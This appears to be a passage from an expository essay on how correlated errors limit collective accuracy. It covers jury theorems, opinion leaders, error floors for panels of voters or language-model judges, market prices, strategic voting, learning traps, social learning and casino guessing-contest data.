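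Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that increasing the group size never makes a correct majority less likely if two conditions hold. Votes must be independent given the problem, and competence must *tend to exceed one half*, which means that P is at least as likely to equal ½ + x as ½ − x for every positive x. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the limit given above, so large groups still make mistakes.

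The proof depends on how adding two voters changes the majority's verdicts. When P is ½ + x, the new voters correct more verdicts than they spoil, and when P is ½ − x, they spoil more than they correct by the same margin. Under the condition, problems with P = ½ + x are at least as common as problems with P = ½ − x, so adding the two voters cannot make the majority less accurate on average.

In one example, voters' competence varies across problems. It is 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 or 0, with probabilities of 10, 20, 35, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. A single voter is right 57 per cent of the time, a majority vote of eleven 61 per cent of the time and a majority vote of 101 64.7 per cent. As the number of voters grows, this figure approaches 65 per cent, because competence is above one half on 65 per cent of problems.

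This theorem avoids a dilemma that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. Independence is plausible only if the problem is described in enough detail to include nearly all the common influences on voters. But most people will be wrong on some problems described in that much detail, so nobody can assume that voters are competent on every problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann require only that high competence be more common than equally low competence. This is plausible, but their argument for it uses no data.

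Education and discussion also matter more under this theorem than under Condorcet's. By Condorcet's theorem, raising competence from 0.51 to 0.6 makes almost no difference to a huge electorate, which is already nearly always right. When competence varies, anything that lifts P from below one half to above it on some problems makes even a huge electorate more reliable. Discussion need not violate independence, because whatever all the voters have heard counts as part of the problem they are voting on.

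### Following an opinion leader

A classic model of dependent votes, which Boland, Proschan and Tong published in 1989, has a leader whom other voters sometimes copy. Suppose the leader is right with probability p. Each of the others copies the leader with probability f, and otherwise votes independently and is right with probability p. Every voter is still right with probability p overall, but given the leader's vote, P can take two values:

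Leader right: P = f + (1 − f)p

Leader wrong: P = (1 − f)p

If the leader is right, P is above one half. If the leader is wrong, P is still above one half as long as f is less than

1 − 1/(2p)

For p = 0.6, this gives the threshold of one in six (about 17 per cent) mentioned earlier. Above it, the majority votes with the leader and is right only 60 per cent of the time. The threshold is 2 per cent for p = 0.51, 33 per cent for p = 0.75 and 44 per cent for p = 0.9. It is always below one half, because when most people copy the leader, the rest can't outvote them.

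If each voter copies the leader one time in ten, the share of correct votes is 64 per cent when the leader is right and 54 per cent when the leader is wrong. Adding voters does not shrink this gap, so the vote share has a permanent error, but the majority verdict is right in both cases.

Just below the threshold, however, the group may have to be very large. When the leader is wrong and voters copy the leader 10 per cent of the time, about 420 voters are enough for the majority to be right with 95 per cent probability. If they copy 16 per cent of the time, it takes about 42,000.

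Above the threshold, the correct answer can still be worked out from the vote shares, even though majority rule fails to find it. Suppose f is 0.3 and p is 0.6. In a very large group, the correct option gets 72 per cent of the votes if the leader is right and 42 per cent if the leader is wrong, so a wrong option gets either 28 or 58 per cent. Someone who knows f and p and sees an option win with 58 per cent can conclude that the leader backed it and that it is wrong.

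### What the best possible rule can achieve

In a very large group of interchangeable voters, the only information in the votes is the share that goes to each option. That share can vary with the circumstances, even within one state. If no share can occur in both states, a rule that matches each share to its state makes no errors. Otherwise, every rule will sometimes be wrong, and adding voters can't fix this.

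Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate the floor for one model in which the shares overlap. They apply it to panels of language models, but the mathematics is the same for people. Each voter i has a hidden score

Zᵢ = √ρ·U + √(1 − ρ)·ξᵢ

where U is a factor common to all the voters, such as how easy the question is, and ξᵢ belongs to voter i alone. All of these factors are independent and have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so any two scores have correlation ρ. A voter is wrong when the score falls below a cut-off, which the model sets so that each voter is right with probability α. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, the cut-off is Φ⁻¹(1 − α).

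Once U is fixed, the voters are independent again. More than half of a large group is wrong exactly when √ρ·U is below the cut-off. Dividing by √ρ gives the group's error rate in the limit:

error → Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

For α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, the cut-off is −0.524. Dividing it by √0.2 gives −1.17, which corresponds to an error floor of 12 per cent. The correlation of 0.2 is between people's hidden scores, and the correlation between two people's errors is about 0.12. The table shows the floor for other values.

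| Accuracy of one voter | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.9% | 12.0% | 22.9% | 27.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.4% | 3.0% | 11.7% | 17.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 0.2% | 3.5% | 7.6% |

The error floor is above zero for every positive ρ, so this model has no threshold like the one in the opinion leader model. A leader who is wrong can lower the share of correct votes only by a fixed amount, but a normally distributed U sometimes makes a question so hard that most voters get it wrong, however many there are.

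Turkmen and colleagues prove that no rule for combining the votes, including majority voting, can have an error rate below 12 per cent. They assume that both answers are equally common and that errors do not depend on which answer is true, and they infer from this symmetry that majority voting is the best rule. Their conclusion is correct, but it does not follow from symmetry alone, because the votes of people who copy a leader have the same symmetry and a better rule exists for them. A vote of 60 to 40 means that either 40 or 60 per cent of the voters are wrong. In this model, the smaller error rate is always more likely if α exceeds one half, so siding with the majority is best.

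Even in an unlimited group, an observer should not be very confident in a narrow majority. With α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, a 60 to 40 majority is right 77 per cent of the time, and an 80 to 20 majority is right 98 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumed the votes were independent would be practically certain of both.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They study judges who vote yes or no, and use the *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets. If votes are written as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and S is the sum of all n votes, the probability of any pattern of votes is proportional to

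exp[(β/2n)·S² + h·S]

The constant β measures how strongly the judges tend to agree, and h pushes all of them towards yes or no. If β is above 1 and h is tiny, a large panel leans heavily to one side, and which side partly depends on chance.

In their theorem, the judges' votes depend on one another differently in the two states. When the true answer is no, β is below 1 and h pushes the judges towards no. When it is yes, β is above 1 and there is a weak push towards yes, which shrinks as the panel grows. One choice of constants gives these results for a very large panel:

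- If the answer is no, 30 per cent of the judges vote yes.
- If the answer is yes, 80 per cent vote yes in five cases out of six, and 20 per cent vote yes in the sixth.

Each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. A rule that uses this accuracy but assumes independent votes follows the majority, so it gives the answer no whenever 20 per cent vote yes. If the two answers are equally common, it is wrong in one case out of twelve, however many judges there are. A rule that accounts for the dependence gives the answer no only if about 30 per cent vote yes. It gives the answer yes when 20 per cent vote yes, because that split never occurs when the correct answer is no. Its error rate approaches zero as the number of judges grows.

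The two results agree once one compares the shares that each state can produce. In the table, every voter is right 70 per cent of the time, both answers are equally common and the group is very large.

| What links the voters | Share of correct votes | Error of majority vote | Error of best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence that misleads one time in six | 80% or 20% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
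| Normal shared factor, ρ = 0.2 | Any share | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Leader whom they copy 40% of the time | 82% or 42% | 30% | 0 |
| Ising model that differs by state | 70% if no; 80% or 20% if yes | 8.3% | 0 |

When the shared evidence can be misleading, an 80 per cent vote for yes can occur in either state, so no rule can determine the state from that vote. If the leader or Ising interactions link the voters instead, each vote share can occur in only one state.

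The zeros in the last column depend on knowing those shares precisely. If the fraction of people who copy the leader varies between 0 and 80 per cent from one vote to the next, the shares for the two states overlap and some error becomes unavoidable. The Ising result also requires the judges' shared failure to occur only when the answer is yes. If it occurred the same way in both states, the panel would be like the jury with misleading evidence.

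Taking the dependence between votes into account can reduce the permanent error even when it can't eliminate it. Suppose that yes is the right answer in only one case out of ten, and that 60 per cent of an unlimited group vote yes in the model of Turkmen and colleagues, with α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2. The probability that the answer is yes is then only 27 per cent, so the best rule answers no, against the majority. A rule that assumes independence gives the votes so much weight that the rarity of yes answers has no effect on its answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove, for a similar model with a shared factor, that assuming independence leaves a permanent error above that of the best rule whenever the two rules can disagree. If both answers are equally common and the judges don't lean towards either, both rules follow the majority and have the same error.

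In another example, three judges vote. A rule that uses the correct accuracy of each judge but assumes independence gives yes a probability of 97 per cent, when the true probability is 4 per cent. However, two of the three judges usually vote for the wrong answer, so the example shows only how large the error can be.

### When a medium-sized group does best

Under Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, larger groups do better only if competence tends to exceed one half, meaning that a competence of one half plus any amount is at least as likely as one half minus that amount. An opinion leader can easily cause this condition to fail. Suppose that everyone, including the leader, is right with probability 0.6, and that the others copy the leader 20 per cent of the time and otherwise judge independently. Each of the others is then right with probability 0.68 when the leader is right and 0.48 when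 the leader is wrong. The condition fails because their competence is sometimes 0.48 but never 0.52. With these numbers, any copying rate above one sixth pushes their competence below one half when the leader is wrong.

| Number of voters | Probability of a correct majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 11 | 72% |
| 39 | 75% |
| 101 | 74% |
| 1,001 | 64% |
| 10,001 | 60% |

With 39 voters, the majority is right about 99 per cent of the time when the leader is right. When the leader is wrong, each voter has a 48 per cent chance of being right, which is close enough to one half that the majority is still right 40 per cent of the time by chance. Adding more voters hardly helps when the leader is right, and it lowers the majority's chance of being right towards zero when the leader is wrong.

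A shared cue can take the leader's place. Animals in a herd or school may all notice the same smell or sound, while each also sees something the others don't. Kao and Couzin (2019), in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, write that small groups often decide most accurately in such environments. As a group grows, it first gains from pooling its members' separate information, but later the correlated information dominates the decision. In the table, the leader's vote could stand for a shared cue that is right 60 per cent of the time, and each animal could follow either that cue or a private one.

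It is less clear how often real groups have a best size, because the peak depends on P falling just below one half whenever the shared cue is wrong. If the fraction who follow the cue instead varies from one decision to the next, with every value between 0 and 40 per cent equally likely, the average is still 20 per cent. But P then tends to exceed one half, so larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones. Their accuracy approaches 77 per cent, compared with 60 per cent when the fraction is fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann consider competence distributions with only a few lopsided values artificial, and this example supports them. But a group could still be too large if the same fraction of its members followed the cue in every decision.

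A large group can also act like a smaller one if it splits into subgroups. In Kao and Couzin's model, each subgroup decides by majority vote, and a second majority vote combines the subgroups' decisions. A minority can then win. Among nine voters in three subgroups of three, four votes are enough if two fall in each of two subgroups. To measure the loss of accuracy, Kao and Couzin define the *effective group size* as the size of an undivided group that would be equally accurate by majority vote. If the members' information is independent, subgroups always reduce accuracy, and they reduce it most when the number of subgroups is close to the square root of the number of members.

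The same loss can be useful if a shared cue is pulling the group towards the wrong answer. Suppose 961 animals follow the cue 20 per cent of the time, as in the table. They are right 64 per cent of the time as one group and 66 per cent in 31 subgroups of 31, which matches an undivided group of about 620. Asking 39 of them at random would give 75 per cent, so the subgroups recover only a little of the accuracy the large group has lost. But Kao and Couzin suggest that subgroups let animals improve their decisions while keeping the other benefits of living in a large group.

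## Voters, traders and observers who act on their own information

Dietrich and Spiekermann's voters each follow their own reading of the evidence and ignore what the others' behaviour reveals. Traders, strategic voters and people who watch their neighbours also draw inferences from what others do. These inferences cannot supply an answer that the pooled signals do not contain. When the signals do contain it, the inferences sometimes help the group find the answer, sometimes delay it and sometimes lead the group to act against its own evidence.

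### Prices

A trader who thinks an asset is worth more than its price buys some, which pushes the price up. The price therefore comes to depend on what all the traders know, and each of them can learn from it. Lou, Parsa and colleagues (2019) study such a market in *Information Aggregation in a Financial Market with General Signal Structure*, where the traders' information may be correlated in any way.

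The market has one asset, whose value θ nobody knows. Each trader belongs to one of a fixed number of *information groups*, such as the subscribers to one newsletter. Each group has a signal, and its members see that signal plus independent errors of their own. There are so many traders that these own errors cancel within each group. Traders dislike risk, and each of them holds the quantity

holding = (expected value − price)/(risk aversion × variance of the value)

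where the expected value and the variance take account of both the trader's own signal and the price. There are also *noise traders*, who buy and sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. All the random quantities are normal, and the traders know every variance and covariance.

Lou and colleagues prove that as the variance of the noise traders' demand approaches zero, the price responds to the group signals exactly as the best estimate of θ based on all of them would. This holds for any correlations between groups, group sizes and attitudes to risk. Attitudes to risk still affect the price, but only through a constant that does not depend on the signals.

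Such a price can still be permanently wrong, because the model assumes that even all the group signals together leave some uncertainty about θ. If the asset is a jar of beans worth a penny each and every trader sees it through the same pane, there is one group, and its signal is θ + c. If the traders also start with the same beliefs as the Bayesian observer described earlier, and the asset is in zero net supply so that nobody needs a discount for bearing risk, the price settles at that observer's best estimate. Its typical error is 24 pence, however many traders there are.

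With several groups of traders, the price can reflect corrections that no single trader could make. In an example from Lou and colleagues, one group knows how many clinical trials a drug company is running, and another knows how many have succeeded. For a given number of successes, more trials are bad news because they mean a lower success rate. With the example's variances and covariances, the number of trials alone leaves 99 per cent of the variance in the company's value unexplained, and the number of successes alone leaves 36 per cent. Together they leave 6 per cent.

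They calculate that when noise trading is heavy, the price has a weight of 0.108 on successes and only −0.0005 on trials. Someone who saw only this price would be left with 87 per cent of the variance. As noise trading vanishes, the weights approach 1.25 and −0.65, and someone who saw only the price would be left with 6 per cent, the same as someone who saw both signals.

Noise makes the price less informative, but without it the theory leads to a paradox that Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made famous. If the price already reflected everything the traders knew, each of them would do best to ignore their own signal. But then no signal would influence trades, so the price could not reflect any of them. Martin Hellwig answered in 1980 that noise gives traders a reason to use their own signals, and that as the noise shrinks, this reason weakens slowly enough for the price to reflect their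 information.

A market with two groups shows what "slowly enough" means. Suppose that the two groups' signals have independent errors of variance s², and that v is the variance of the noise traders' demand. Let Q be the amount by which a group's demand rises when its signal rises by one unit. A trader in one group can work out from the price the other group's signal plus an error of variance v/Q². The formula for holdings then gives

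Q = (1/γ)[1/s² − 1/(s² + v/Q²)]

where γ measures the group's risk aversion. When v is small, Q is roughly proportional to the cube root of v. If noise trading becomes 1,000 times less variable, traders rely on their own signals only a tenth as much. The noise in what the price reveals, v/Q², still falls to about a tenth of its earlier value.

Real noise trading does not vanish, and the model makes the strong assumption that traders understand the whole pattern of correlation. Within the model, though, correlation between groups never stops the price from reflecting their information, so any error that remains in the limit is one the pooled signals could not have removed.

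### Voting as if one's vote decides the result

Suppose all voters want the better candidate to win and differ only in what they have seen. Unlike traders, they have no price to watch, but they can still reason about one another. A vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied, so a strategic voter should judge which candidate is better on the assumption that the others have tied.

Mandler (2012), in *The fragility of information aggregation in large elections*, adds uncertainty about how voters' signals relate to the truth. He finds that even if this uncertainty is arbitrarily small, the candidate who is less likely to be the right one, given those signals, can win a large election with probability near 1.

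In one example, two candidates, A and B, are equally likely to be the better one. In 99 elections out of 100, each voter's signal favours the better candidate with probability 0.7. In the remaining election the probability is 0.45, perhaps because of a misleading scandal, and no voter knows which kind of election it is. Given the kind of election and the better candidate, the signals are independent. Uncertainty about the kind of election creates a correlation of only 0.003 between two voters' signals being right.

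| Share of signals that favour A | Better candidate | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | B | 49.5% |
| 45% | A | 0.5% |
| 55% | B | 0.5% |
| 70% | A | 49.5% |

Anyone who could count the signals of a large electorate would know which candidate is better, because any given split of the signals occurs only when one particular candidate is better.

Suppose that all 75 voters vote against their own signals. A voter's choice then matters only if the other 74 votes are tied. A tie is about 437 times as likely when signals are right 45 per cent of the time as when they are right 70 per cent of the time. This outweighs the odds of 99 to 1 against signals being misleading, and leaves her signal with slightly less than an even chance of being right, so she does better to vote against it. Voting this way is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing their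 own behaviour alone. But in a large electorate it elects the worse candidate 99 per cent of the time.

Even if only one election in a million is misleading, voting against one's signal is an equilibrium for any electorate of at least 187 voters, and the worse candidate then wins almost every time.

McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, shows that if a group does well when its members vote sincerely, meaning that they follow their own signals, then there is also a Nash equilibrium in which it does well. The combination of strategies with the highest probability of electing the better candidate must be an equilibrium, because if one voter could raise that probability by changing strategy alone, the combination would not have been the best. This argument requires the voters to share a goal, but it does not require their signals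 to be independent. Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, therefore apply it to jurors whose signals depend on one another in any way.

The two results are compatible because a voting game can have several equilibria. In the example, suppose voters whose signal favours B always vote for B, and those whose signal favours A vote for A five times out of six. A then wins a large election only if more than 60 per cent of the signals favour A. This gives the right result in three rows of the table, or 99.5 per cent of the time. The best strategies for an electorate of any size do at least as well, and by McLennan's argument they are an equilibrium. But if everybody else is voting against their signals, no voter can bring about this better equilibrium alone.

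A real electorate seems unlikely to settle on voting against its own evidence, but sincere voting is not an equilibrium in the example. If everybody else votes sincerely, a tie is equally strong evidence of a misleading election, so a strategic voter should again vote against her signal. Voters who never think about ties would do well, since a sincere majority is right 99 per cent of the time. The danger arises when voters slightly doubt everyone's evidence and reason carefully about a tie, which is very unlikely.

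Strategic voting can also prevent a group from making an error. In one of Peleg and Zamir's examples, fewer than half of the jurors get signals that are usually right, and the others always get the wrong signal. If the well-informed jurors make up 30 per cent of the jury and their signals are right 60 per cent of the time, only 18 per cent of votes are correct when everyone follows their signal. If the misinformed jurors know that they are misinformed and toss coins instead, 53 per cent of votes are correct, and a large jury is almost always right.

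### Questions that votes cannot answer

Even the best equilibrium in the example elects the wrong candidate when 45 per cent of the signals favour A, although the signals contain the answer. The explanation is a geometric fact about voting. Let x be the share of signals that favour A, and suppose that voters with those signals vote for A with probability a, and the rest with probability b. The share of votes for A in a large electorate is

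ax + b(1 − x)

This is a straight line in x, so it crosses one half at most once. But as x rises from 30 to 70 per cent, the better candidate changes from B to A, back to B and then to A again, so no choice of a and b can match all three changes.

*Full Information Equivalence in Large Elections* (Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga, 2021) turns this into a general condition. With two alternatives, each state of the world produces its own mixture of signals, which can be plotted as a point. Some voting strategy makes a large electorate choose correctly in practically every state if and only if a flat surface can separate the points where one alternative is better from the points where the other is. If such a surface exists, there is also an equilibrium that succeeds, though other equilibria may fail. If none exists, voters would fail even if they could all commit to a strategy in advance.

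*On the Possibility of Information Aggregation in Large Elections* (Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, gives a simple political example. An incumbent deserves re-election only if her policies are moderate, but each voter's signal indicates only whether she leans left or right. Suppose the share of "left" signals is 20 per cent if she is far to the right, 50 per cent if she is moderate and 80 per cent if she is far to the left. Counting the signals would show whether she is moderate, but voting cannot, because her expected vote share changes linearly with the share of "left" signals. If it is above one half at 50 per cent, it must also be above one half at 20 or at 80.

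A wider range of signals can solve the problem. Let some voters get the signal "moderate", with these frequencies:

| Incumbent's true position | "Left" | "Moderate" | "Right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Moderate | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Far right | 10% | 30% | 60% |

If everybody with the signal "moderate" votes for the incumbent, and the others do so one time in five, she gets 52 per cent of the votes when she is moderate and 44 per cent when she is not. Barelli and colleagues prove that when there are at least as many kinds of signal as there are states, some way of voting elects the right candidate for almost every set of signal frequencies. They also show that failure is not a rare exception when states greatly outnumber signals, and they suspect that this is often the case for real political questions, which involve many issues at once.

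A different ballot would not help. In the 2021 version, Barelli and colleagues prove that approval voting, in which voters may back several candidates, succeeds in a large electorate exactly where plurality voting does. With two candidates, the same is true of a supermajority rule. The voters' signals together contain the answer, but a single vote fails to extract it, however many people vote. Letting the voters talk would help, since people who want the same result have no reason to hide their signals. Several rounds of voting might also help.

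### Choosing which sources to consult

The traders and voters receive their signals without choosing them. People who choose their sources may all choose the same inferior one. *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* shows that this can happen among people who each consult one source, make an estimate and then leave, even though they all publish what they learn from their source.

Suppose visitors to a workshop want to know the weight ω of a stone, and each of them can take one reading. They can choose between three measurements, all with independent random errors of variance 1:

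- Weighing the stone on a plain scale gives ω plus an error.
- Weighing it on a sensitive scale gives 3ω + b plus an error, where b is a fixed and unknown offset.
- Reading the sensitive scale when it is empty gives b plus an error.

The sensitive scale's offset is a shared error because it is the same in every reading. Unlike the pane's distortion, it can be measured directly.

Each visitor wants only the best possible estimate today. Dividing the sensitive scale's reading by 3 gives the weight with an error of variance (B + 1)/9, where B is the variance of the visitor's beliefs about b. This is worse than the plain scale's variance of 1 whenever B is above 8. Reading the empty scale doesn't help the first visitor, because by itself it gives no information about the stone. So if B is above 8, she uses the plain scale. Nobody learns anything about b from her reading, so every later visitor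 faces the same choice and also uses the plain scale.

The community still learns the weight, because the variance of its estimate after t visitors is about 1/t, which approaches zero. If half of the visitors had weighed the stone on the sensitive scale and the other half had read that scale empty, subtracting one average from the other and dividing by 3 would have given a variance of 4/(9t). Because of the trap, the community therefore needs 2.25 times as many readings to reach the same accuracy. This ratio grows without limit as the scale becomes more sensitive. If the reading were 20ω + b, the ratio would be 100, although visitors would fall into the trap only if the variance of their beliefs about b were above 399.

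According to the paper, such traps cannot occur if nobody can learn the state without also learning every offset. People then eventually consult the best sources in the best proportions, whatever they believed at the start. Without the plain scale, visitors must learn b in order to learn ω, and so they find out how good the sensitive scale is. The plain scale causes the trap because it lets them learn ω without learning b.

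The workshop's owner can break the trap by reading the empty scale once and posting the result. The variance of beliefs about b then falls below 1, and the sensitive scale becomes the best choice for the next visitor. Another remedy is to reward people for estimates based on several readings of their own, which gives them a reason to take a reading that becomes useful only later.

### Watching what other people do

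The visitors to the workshop publish their readings, but more often people see only each other's actions. Those actions can then become correlated even if people's signals are independent.

*Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) studies a group that faces the same question repeatedly. In one example, shop owners in separate towns sell the same new product. Demand is either high in every town or low in every town, and the best price differs between the two cases. In every period, each owner sees how many customers come in, chooses a price, and then sees the other owners' prices. Given the true level of demand, the numbers of customers in different shops are independent. The owners are perfect Bayesians who care only about the current period.

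For an owner learning alone, the probability of choosing the wrong price after t periods falls roughly like e^(−rt), where r measures the speed of learning. If n owners shared their customer numbers, they would learn n times as fast. Harel and colleagues prove that if they see only one another's prices, their speed of learning has a limit, however many of them there are. When the signals are normally distributed, the limit is 4r. In the long run, four owners who shared their signals would therefore make mistakes less often than a million who watched one another's prices.

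A wrong consensus can last a long time. Suppose demand is high, but by bad luck all the owners begin with the low price. An owner will raise her price only if the evidence from her own customers outweighs the evidence implied by the other owners' agreement. That agreement becomes stronger evidence each period, because each of the others could have raised their price and did not.

Measure evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which adds up over time. Let μ be the amount of evidence for high demand that an owner's own customers supply per period, on average, when demand is in fact high. With normal signals, μ equals 4r. An owner breaks away if her total exceeds some threshold that grows by q per period. The probability that one owner's total is still below the threshold after t periods falls like e^(−λt), where λ = (μ − q)²/(4μ). Observing that another owner has not broken away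 is therefore evidence of strength λ per period for low demand, and the threshold must match the evidence from all n − 1 of the others:

q = (n − 1)(μ − q)²/(4μ)

The more owners there are, the closer q must be to μ. The threshold then rises almost as fast as a typical owner's evidence, so it is not especially unlikely that nobody has crossed it. The probability that all n owners are still wrong falls like e^(−nλt), and no owner can learn faster than that rate. Solving the equation gives the limits in the last column.

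| Number of owners | Speed if they share signals | Greatest possible speed if they see only prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.8 |
| No limit | No limit | 4 |

When the owners agree on the wrong price for a long time, nearly all of them have customer numbers that, taken alone, point to the right one. Harel and colleagues prove this for any signal distribution, and therefore call the phenomenon rational groupthink. Each owner ignores her own good evidence because she believes the others' agreement reflects more of it, but that agreement comes mostly from others ignoring their own evidence.

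These are long-run speeds, so Harel and colleagues also examined the first few periods. They let the group grow while weakening each person's signal, so that the group's combined signals in each period are always worth one normal signal with mean 1 or −1 and variance 1. As the group grows, everyone follows the first period's majority for any fixed number of later periods, with probability approaching 1. That majority is right about 79 per cent of the time. Pooling the signals would have made the group right 84 per cent of the time after one period and 99.9 per cent after ten.

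In a group of a given size, a wrong consensus always breaks eventually, so the errors vanish, but the group learns too slowly. This slowness depends on people seeing only a limited set of actions. If each owner announced her exact probability of high demand, the others could work out her signal from the change in it, and watching would be as good as sharing signals. Harel and colleagues assume that nobody chooses a price to influence or test the others. They conjecture that their results would hold without this assumption but have not proved it.

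### Neighbours with signals of different quality

A numerical estimate reveals more than a choice between two prices, but the people who report estimates may all have listened to the same source. *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2019) begins with an example in which a single well-informed source announces an estimate of the state. Many news outlets combine it with their own independent research and publish their conclusions, which are all that a reader sees.

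Suppose the source's error and the error in each outlet's own research both have variance 1. Each outlet then gives equal weight to the source and its own research, so the average across very many outlets is θ plus half of the source's error. Reweighting the outlets cannot remove this half while they are all alike, as with the experts who had all read the same published measurements.

Now suppose half of the outlets do worse research, with an error of variance 3. They give their own research a weight of only a quarter, so their average is θ plus three quarters of the source's error. The worse research lets a reader who knows this remove the permanent error, because three times the average of the good outlets minus twice the average of the poor ones is exactly θ. The same subtraction works for guests with unequal loadings, but here the loadings differ because the outlets rationally adjusted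 to the quality of their research.

Only a reader who understands the outlets benefits. A reader who averages them all is left with five eighths of the source's error, more than when all the outlets were good.

Dasaratha and colleagues let the state change over time, as the demand for a crop does. In each period, the state equals a fixed fraction of its previous value plus a random shock. People see their neighbours' recent estimates and a private signal of the current state. The estimates mix new information with old, and the neighbours have only the old information in common. At best, people can learn the previous period's exact state from these estimates.

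Suppose the state keeps 90 per cent of its value each period, the shocks have variance 1, and each private signal has an error of variance 10. Everyone sees only the latest estimates of a very large number of others. The table gives the variance of each person's error once the process has settled down.

| Quality of private signals | Variance of a person's error |
|---|---|
| Variance 10 for everyone | 1.80 |
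| Variance 10 for half the people | 0.91 |
| Variance 20 for the other half | 0.95 |

In the mixed population, people can work out the previous state exactly by comparing the averages of the two halves. Even those with the poorer signals do much better than anyone in the population where every signal is good. Dasaratha and colleagues conclude that the diversity of signals can matter more than their precision, and they see this as a reason for organisations to let members specialise.

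This uniform population fails partly because its memory is so short. If only one member also remembered the average estimate from one period earlier, that member could subtract the old information and recover the previous state exactly. If everybody used two past averages, the subtraction would no longer be exact, because each average would also depend on an earlier one that nobody remembers. Dasaratha and colleagues show that when all signals have the same quality, people in some networks combine information far less well than is possible, even though each observes a great many neighbours.

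The benefit of mixed signal qualities does not depend on enormous crowds. In calculations for real social networks of several hundred people with 10 to 20 neighbours each, a mixture still led to much better learning. The people in these calculations understand how their neighbours' estimates are correlated and give some neighbours negative weight. If people use simpler rules, such as DeGroot's repeated averaging adapted to a changing state, nobody reaches the best possible accuracy, however diverse the signals are.

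## Experiments and field data on groups of people

Researchers can measure a crowd's shared error directly if they know the right answer and have so many guesses that individual errors nearly cancel out in the average. Three contests at Holland Casino, the Dutch state-owned casino chain, come close to meeting these conditions. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, every visitor could guess how many small objects were in a transparent container shaped like a champagne glass, and the closest guess won €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) used the casino's records to analyse 1.2 million guesses by about 160,000 players a year in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*.

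A minority of enormous guesses pulled the plain average up to between 4.5 and 10 times the true number, and it was closer to the truth than only 10 to 14 per cent of the individual guesses. Van Dolder and van den Assem therefore took the logarithm of each guess divided by the true number. A correct guess then scores 0, and guesses of half and twice the truth score −0.69 and +0.69, so they cancel. Averaging these scores is equivalent to taking the *geometric mean* of the guesses. Individual guesses had a mean squared error of a little over 3 on this scale, so they were typically wrong by a factor of about six.

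| Contest | True number | Geometric mean | Squared error of one guess | Squared error of the geometric mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 12,564 | 10,168 (−19%) | 3.12 | 0.04 | 70 |
| 2014 | 23,363 | 15,986 (−32%) | 3.07 | 0.14 | 21 |
| 2015 | 22,186 | 41,278 (+86%) | 3.45 | 0.39 | 9 |

The last column gives the crowd's effective number of sources. It is approximate because the figures for a single guess come from players who guessed more than once, while the geometric means cover every entry. In 2015, more than 400,000 guesses were equivalent to about nine independent ones. An analyst who treated the players' errors as independent would have reported a standard error of about 0.5 per cent for an estimate that was 86 per cent too high.

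Using the geometric mean of the 2013 guesses instead of the plain average cut the error from 496 per cent to 19 per cent, so the guesses contained far more information than the plain average captured. It is less clear that they contained enough to correct the remaining 19 per cent. Data from past contests would not have helped in 2015, because the shared error changed direction. Correcting for the average error of 2013 and 2014 would have raised the 2015 estimate by about a third, to 2.5 times the true number.

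The contests do not show where the shared error came from. The glass may have distorted everyone's view, or the objects may have packed together in an unexpected way. Players could also talk to one another, so some may have passed on a bad guess.

### Asking the same person again

Many players guessed several times, so the contests also show how much of a person's own error lasts from one answer to the next. Unlimited answers from one person, which remove only the changing part of that error, are as accurate as single answers from T different people, where

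T = 1 + (variance of the changing part)/(variance of the lasting part)

Later guesses tended to be better than earlier ones, so averaging them in order mixes learning with averaging. To remove the effect of learning, van Dolder and van den Assem averaged each player's guesses in random order. They found a T between 1.46 and 1.57, so the lasting part had about twice the variance of the changing part. With learning included, T is between 1.59 and 2.06, so averaging endless guesses from one person is hardly better than averaging one guess each from two people. In 2013, the average of a player's first two guesses had a squared error of 2.47, compared with 3.12 for the first guess alone. The average of two different players' first guesses would have had a squared error of about 1.6.

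Waiting between guesses helps because people forget how they reached the earlier answer. The correlation between a player's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they entered both at once and about 0.5 when several weeks passed between them. The part of the covariance that fades with time halved about every eight days. Even with unlimited waiting, T would be only 1.75 to 1.99.

The players chose their own delays, so those who came back weeks later may have differed from those who entered two guesses on one visit. Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning the delay. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which people answered eight general-knowledge questions and then unexpectedly had to answer them again, either at once or three weeks later. Averaging the two answers helped more after three weeks. It is unclear whether this result holds up, because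 van Dolder and van den Assem write that a preregistered replication did not find the benefit of delay, while a later paper cites the same replication as having found it.

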